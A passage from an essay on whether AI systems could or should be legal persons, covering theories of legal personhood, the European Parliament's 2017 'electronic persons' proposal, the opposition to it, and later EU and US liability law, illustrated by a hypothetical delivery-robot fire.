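Fasel's definition would suit a robot that could suffer, but it fits the trading agent poorly because he describes fundamental rights as protecting their holders' basic interests, and the agent has none. He deals with the agent better in his other suggestion, that different areas of law may have different kinds of legal person with no single feature in common. In 2020, for example, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court considered a proposal for fundamental rights for primates and found that the Civil Code's definition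 of a person did not apply throughout Swiss law. On this approach, the agent could be a person in contract law and the robot a person in constitutional law.

Kurki prefers a single bundle because he thinks the incidents work together. The trading agent example gives this view some support, since ordering an agent to pay damages achieves little if it cannot own money.

Hermansson disputes the claim that no incident is necessary. As far as he can find, every legal person in existing law has some form of standing, can benefit from special rights and can own property. He therefore proposes a fixed core of the positions needed to hold and trade property and to defend it in court, plus a looser group of typical but unnecessary ones, such as protection of life. A lawyer who learned that something was a legal person could then conclude that it could own things and go to court, neither of which Kurki's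 definition guarantees.

The two theories give different answers about AI. Under Hermansson's theory, the trading agent is a legal person because it has everything in the core. The protected household robots are not, unless they can also own property and make contracts, at least through representatives. Kurki would probably call them persons even if they couldn't.

Hermansson is persuasive about standing, because rights that nobody can enforce in court are of little use, but he is less persuasive about property. The fact that all existing legal persons can own property does not show that every future one must be able to. A legislature could protect robots from destruction and appoint someone to sue for them without letting them own anything.

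### Kurki and Slosser

Kurki asks which definition best fits lawyers' settled beliefs about who is a legal person. Slosser studies how such beliefs form and how language changes them. Their bodies of work are separate, so any comparison is an inference, but they could help each other in at least one way. Researchers testing the wording of AI cases could ask about each of Kurki's incidents, since a single question about whether an AI is a "person" would miss differences between them. Lawyers who read that the trading agent was like a company might let it own money but see no reason to protect it from deletion. Those who read about its "mind" might want to protect it from deletion but not let it own money.

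Hermansson describes Kurki's concept as having a prototype structure, which makes it similar to Slosser's view of legal categories. But Kurki compares legal positions, such as the ability to own property or sue, while people may also be influenced by a human voice or fluent conversation. A judge could work through Kurki's whole list and still favour an AI that sounded more human, and Slosser's method could help detect this influence.

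The two conflict if lawyers' beliefs are unstable, because Kurki uses those beliefs as evidence for his definition. If lawyers changed their minds about an AI when the word "agent" replaced "software", their beliefs about AI would be poor evidence for any definition. This would do limited damage to Kurki's definition, because he relies mainly on firmer beliefs, such as that babies are legal persons and cows are not.

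However, even firm beliefs may reflect the values of their time. In *Animals, slaves, and beyond*, Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu (2021) examine the role of values in the beliefs that Kurki starts from. Common-law lawyers once treated a husband and wife as one person for many purposes. A definition that fitted this belief would have described the law accurately without justifying it. Kurki can accept that, since he separates the question of what a legal person is from who should be one.

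They would also differ over New Zealand's river. Kurki denies that a river can itself be a legal person, whatever a statute provides. Someone using Slosser's method would treat the statute as evidence that the concept of legal personhood was changing and study the language that made the change seem reasonable.

*The Concept of Legal Personhood* (2026), by Claudio Novelli, combines the two kinds of inquiry. Novelli, who was also first author of the paper on the word "artificial", devotes a chapter to traditional and cluster conceptions before proposing a "radial" one. According to the publisher's description, legal personhood has a core case, often the adult citizen of sound mind, and people extend it to new entities through metaphor and similar mental tools.

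This is compatible with much of Kurki's theory, because a persuasive comparison with an adult citizen might explain why legislators gave companies so many of the incidents. The two accounts could conflict over an AI that had nearly all the incidents but that hardly anyone could imagine as a person, since Kurki would still have to call it a legal person.

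## The European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons and what became of it

The best-known official proposal to make machines legal persons appears in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. In it, members asked the European Commission to consider six options for compensating people harmed by robots. The last was to create a legal status for robots "in the long run", so that the most sophisticated autonomous ones could be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

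The resolution did not change the law. In the EU the Commission normally drafts legislation, and the Parliament can only ask it to. As the law firm Dentons explained at the time, the Commission could draw up a directive or refuse, but had to justify a refusal. Members set out what they wanted in the directive in an annex, where they asked for compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund but did not mention electronic persons. They also wrote that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

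Members of the Parliament were worried about robots that learn. The existing rules worked if a victim could trace the harm to someone who could have foreseen and prevented it. A robot that learns from its own experience might do something nobody foresaw, and the victim might then be unable to get compensation from anyone. Members had physical machines in mind. Their description of a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support", so a chatbot would not have qualified.

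### A fire caused by a delivery robot

Suppose a courier company buys a delivery robot that keeps adjusting its routes based on experience. It takes a shortcut through Elena's garden, knocks over a lit barbecue and burns down her house. She loses €400,000 and has no insurance.

Under the law in 2017, Elena could sue the courier company, but in many countries she would have to prove that it had been careless. She could also sue the manufacturer under the EU's 1985 directive on product liability without proving carelessness, but she would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the fire. The courier company would reply that it had maintained the robot properly, and the manufacturer would reply that the robot had learned the shortcut after leaving the factory. Elena might get no compensation, even though both companies could afford to pay it.

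If the robot were an electronic person, she could sue it. She could use its registration number to look up in an EU register who had paid into its fund and the limit of its liability for property damage. If the law also made the robot strictly liable, she would only have to show that it caused the fire, not that anyone was at fault. The money would come from the manufacturer, the owner or whoever else had contributed to the fund, unless the law let the robot keep what it earned from deliveries.

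Suppose the fund contains only €250,000. The Parliament did not specify who would cover the missing €150,000. If the robot's liability were added to everyone else's, Elena could still try to recover the rest from the two companies, with the same problems of proof. If it replaced theirs, she would bear the loss herself.

Another option on the Parliament's list carries the same danger without creating a new legal person. Members suggested that manufacturers, programmers, owners or users might have limited liability if they paid into a compensation fund or jointly took out insurance. Elena most needs to know whether the fund's limit also protects the companies. She would have a better case if the robot had injured her, because members insisted that the law should not restrict compensation for harm other than property damage merely because a non-human agent caused it.

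### Insurance without personhood

Insurance alone would not help Elena, since an insurer normally pays only if its customer is liable. But legislators could make the courier company strictly liable for its robots and require it to insure them. Elena would then recover the full €400,000, if the policy covered that much. If the company had not bought a policy, a general compensation fund could pay instead. The Parliament took this model from motor insurance, which does not require treating cars as persons.

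Personhood would add a single defendant that owns the fund. In *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, Delcker (2018) reports that Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, asked who should be responsible for a decision that an algorithm makes autonomously, and proposed giving robots legal personality "like companies have". Delcker also reports that supporters imagined a compulsory insurance scheme that a robot would help to finance from wealth it accumulated over its existence.

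This argument is weak for a delivery robot. The courier company chose to put the robot on the pavement and profits from its deliveries, so the company is an obvious candidate to pay. The argument is stronger for a system that nobody runs any longer, such as the trading agent whose bank had withdrawn from its company, because a rule about operators would apply to no one. Even then, personhood would help a victim only if the system had money.

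### The open letter

According to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter against the proposal in March 2018. The letter became public in April with 156 signatories from 14 countries, and by 8 June it had 257. Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, quotes the signatories as saying that an electronic person would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

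The full text appears in UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots*. The signatories disputed the claim that liability for autonomous robots would be impossible to prove, and blamed it on science fiction and an exaggerated idea of what robots could do. They also rejected each legal model for the new status. If robots had the status of natural persons, they would acquire human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship. The company model would not fit because human beings represent and direct a company. A trust would also need a human trustee.

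The point about human rights addresses something the Parliament had not proposed. The point about companies is better, but it shows only that a robot would need a human representative, as a child does. Nevejans had already considered this reply in *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study she wrote for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee in October 2016. She argued that if there is a person behind the robot, making the robot a legal person adds complexity but achieves nothing, and that if there is nobody behind it, a machine without consciousness or a will cannot take part in legal life.

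The first half of this dilemma is unconvincing. Companies also have people behind them, yet their personhood achieves a great deal because it protects shareholders' savings from the company's debts. An electronic person could protect a manufacturer in the same way, which gives victims a good reason to object to it.

Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who had drafted the Parliament's report, replied on 13 April. Hansens reports in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she said the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the status. She herself preferred to hold responsible whoever was best placed to prevent the risk.

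### Chesterman's and Bryson's objections

In *From Slaves to Synths*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) calls the two usual grounds for AI personhood instrumental, meaning usefulness, and inherent, meaning moral worth. The Parliament's proposal relied only on instrumental reasons. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI systems persons for either kind of reason, but that none has to and none should at present.

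Chesterman's instrumental objection is that manufacturers could use an AI system's personhood to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its maker could tell a victim to claim from the car, which is pointless if the car owns nothing. Courts sometimes make shareholders pay when they have used a company for fraud, but Chesterman expects that giving AI developers similar protection would make the existing problems of limited liability worse. He would keep people responsible and require them to have enough money or insurance to cover the harm. That requirement would meet his objection without personhood, and it would also meet it if a legislature did create electronic persons, since the law could require each one to have an adequate fund.

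On inherent reasons for personhood, Chesterman argues that machines simulate responses and do not suffer, and that fluent conversation is not evidence of experience. He is right about conversation, but his flat denial that machines suffer is hard to defend because he also writes that we do not yet understand consciousness even in ourselves. He would reconsider if a system showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

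Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its governance, is less open to this. In her May 2026 blog post *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, she says that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer. She warns that giving responsibility to anything people can manufacture and quickly copy would make it "just a vector of power for capital".

If the courier company made each of its 10,000 robots a separate person with €5,000, Elena could recover only €5,000 from the one that burned down her house, while the company kept the profits from the other 9,999. Businesses can already limit their liability by dividing into subsidiaries, but copying software is cheaper than running companies. A high minimum fund for each robot would solve much of this problem, but not the problem of copied persons that could also fund political campaigns or vote. Bryson's concern for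 democracy is stronger in that case, though the Parliament had not proposed giving electronic persons such rights.

### EU law since 2017

The Parliament abandoned the idea within four years. On 20 October 2020 it passed *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Members wrote there that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because harm from AI is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". They accepted that a victim might be unable to trace the harm to a particular human decision, so they proposed making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable without the victim having to trace it.

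The European Parliament now wanted strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems, and compared an operator to the owner of a car. For other systems, the law would presume that operators were at fault unless they proved they had taken due care. Elena would have had a good claim against the courier company either way. Members rejected a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in insurance. Some critics, including Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, argued that the Parliament was wrong to refuse personhood.

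The Commission never proposed electronic persons. The AI Act of 2024, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the first legal framework on AI, regulates the people and organisations that develop, sell and use AI systems. It imposes no duties on the systems themselves. The Act is mainly meant to prevent harm, so it would not give Elena a claim for her house.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in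 October that members of the Parliament were split over whether to bring such rules back.

Only the reform of product liability was adopted. According to the European Commission's page *Liability for defective products*, the rules date from 1985 and were updated in 2024. The new directive covers software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Some will miss that deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

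If the robot that burned down Elena's house went on sale after that date, she could claim from its manufacturer without proving fault. She would still have to show that the robot was defective, but a court would take its ability to keep learning into account, so the manufacturer could not simply blame what it learned after the sale. If the technology made the defect excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume it once she showed it was likely. The directive also lets member states set up compensation schemes for when the liable company is insolvent. The EU has therefore dealt with much of the problem that members described in 2017 by treating the robot as a product.

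ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive will make a company selling an AI agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The bakery whose agent signed a ruinous flour contract would therefore get nothing under the directive. Making the agent an electronic person would not obviously help the bakery either, since the agent had no money of its own.

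### American bans

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood. A 2022 Idaho law forbids granting personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person. In 2024 Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for a list of things that includes AI, plants, land and bodies of water. A more detailed Ohio bill, introduced in 2025, would stop AI systems from owning property, managing companies or marrying.

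The European Parliament decided that legal personality was unnecessary for compensating victims, a conclusion that could change if circumstances do. The American laws rule out legal personality for any purpose. Since the Idaho and Utah laws also cover nature and animals, their supporters were probably thinking about rights for rivers at least as much as about AI.

These bans may achieve less than they appear to. A company run by an AI agent is still a company, and banning personhood for the agent does not clearly affect the company. A ban also does not compensate anybody. If Elena lived in Idaho, she would know she could not sue the robot, but she would still need to find someone who had to pay.

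### Did the word "person" defeat the proposal?

Slosser's method suggests an explanation for the hostility in Europe, though he does not offer it himself. The Parliament had proposed a narrow device for paying damages, but it used the word "person", whose typical example is a human being. On this account, readers of "electronic person" assumed the device had human features that it did not need.

There is some evidence for this. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) says it was unfortunate that most news reports led with "personhood" when the draft covered much else. IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry* suggests they did so because personhood is "such a loaded topic", even though Delvaux had compared the status to that of a company. The Parliament's resolution did not help, since it begins with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem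 and later contrasts autonomous robots with "simple tools in the hands of other actors". A reader who accepts that contrast will want to know what a robot is if it is not a tool, and "person" is the obvious answer. The essay *Tool or Colleague* similarly argues that merely describing language models often makes them seem like persons.

The 2016 draft would have given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations". Given that wording, Nevejans fairly asked in her study whether a farm robot could then demand leave. Members removed the phrase before they adopted the resolution, but the signatories of the 2018 letter still argued that a robot might acquire human rights. They objected to the electronic person but did not mention the option of limiting manufacturers' liability, although that option threatened victims more directly.

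The rival explanation is that critics objected to the proposal's effect on liability. Nevejans told Delcker that with legal personhood "we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who also signed, called the Parliament's position a "slimy way" for manufacturers to escape responsibility. Nevejans had already recommended insurance and a compensation fund in 2016 as far better ways to compensate victims. She had also recognized that the draft did not depend on robots being conscious, so she had not simply mistaken a financial device for a claim about minds.

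The draft gave critics a further reason for suspicion. Under it, the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsibility other parties should bear. Members reversed this in the adopted text, making the trainer's responsibility grow with the robot's autonomy, but anyone who had followed the proposal from the beginning had seen the earlier version.

Both explanations are partly right. The word "person" probably accounts for much of the publicity and for the letter's argument about human rights. It does not account for the objections about liability, which Chesterman shares even though he knows that companies are persons without being human. Calling the device a "registered robot fund" would have avoided questions about its dignity, but Elena would still have been €150,000 short.

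The Parliament's own reasons for dropping the idea in 2020 were mostly about liability too, although it also proposed clarifying that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience", wording that links the two. By then members were comparing the operator to a car owner. In the 2026 dispute that Stanciuc describes, a Green member compared faulty AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Existing law already makes somebody pay for harm caused by cars and chargers. Based on Slosser's work, we would expect these comparisons to shape the result, but politicians may equally have picked them because they had already decided who should pay.

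An experiment like those planned for COLLAGE could help show whether the liability objection depends on the word "person". It could call the scheme an "electronic person" for some lawyers and a "registered robot fund" for others, then ask both groups about the robot's rights and who should cover a shortfall. If the name changed only the answers about rights, the liability objection would not depend on the word.
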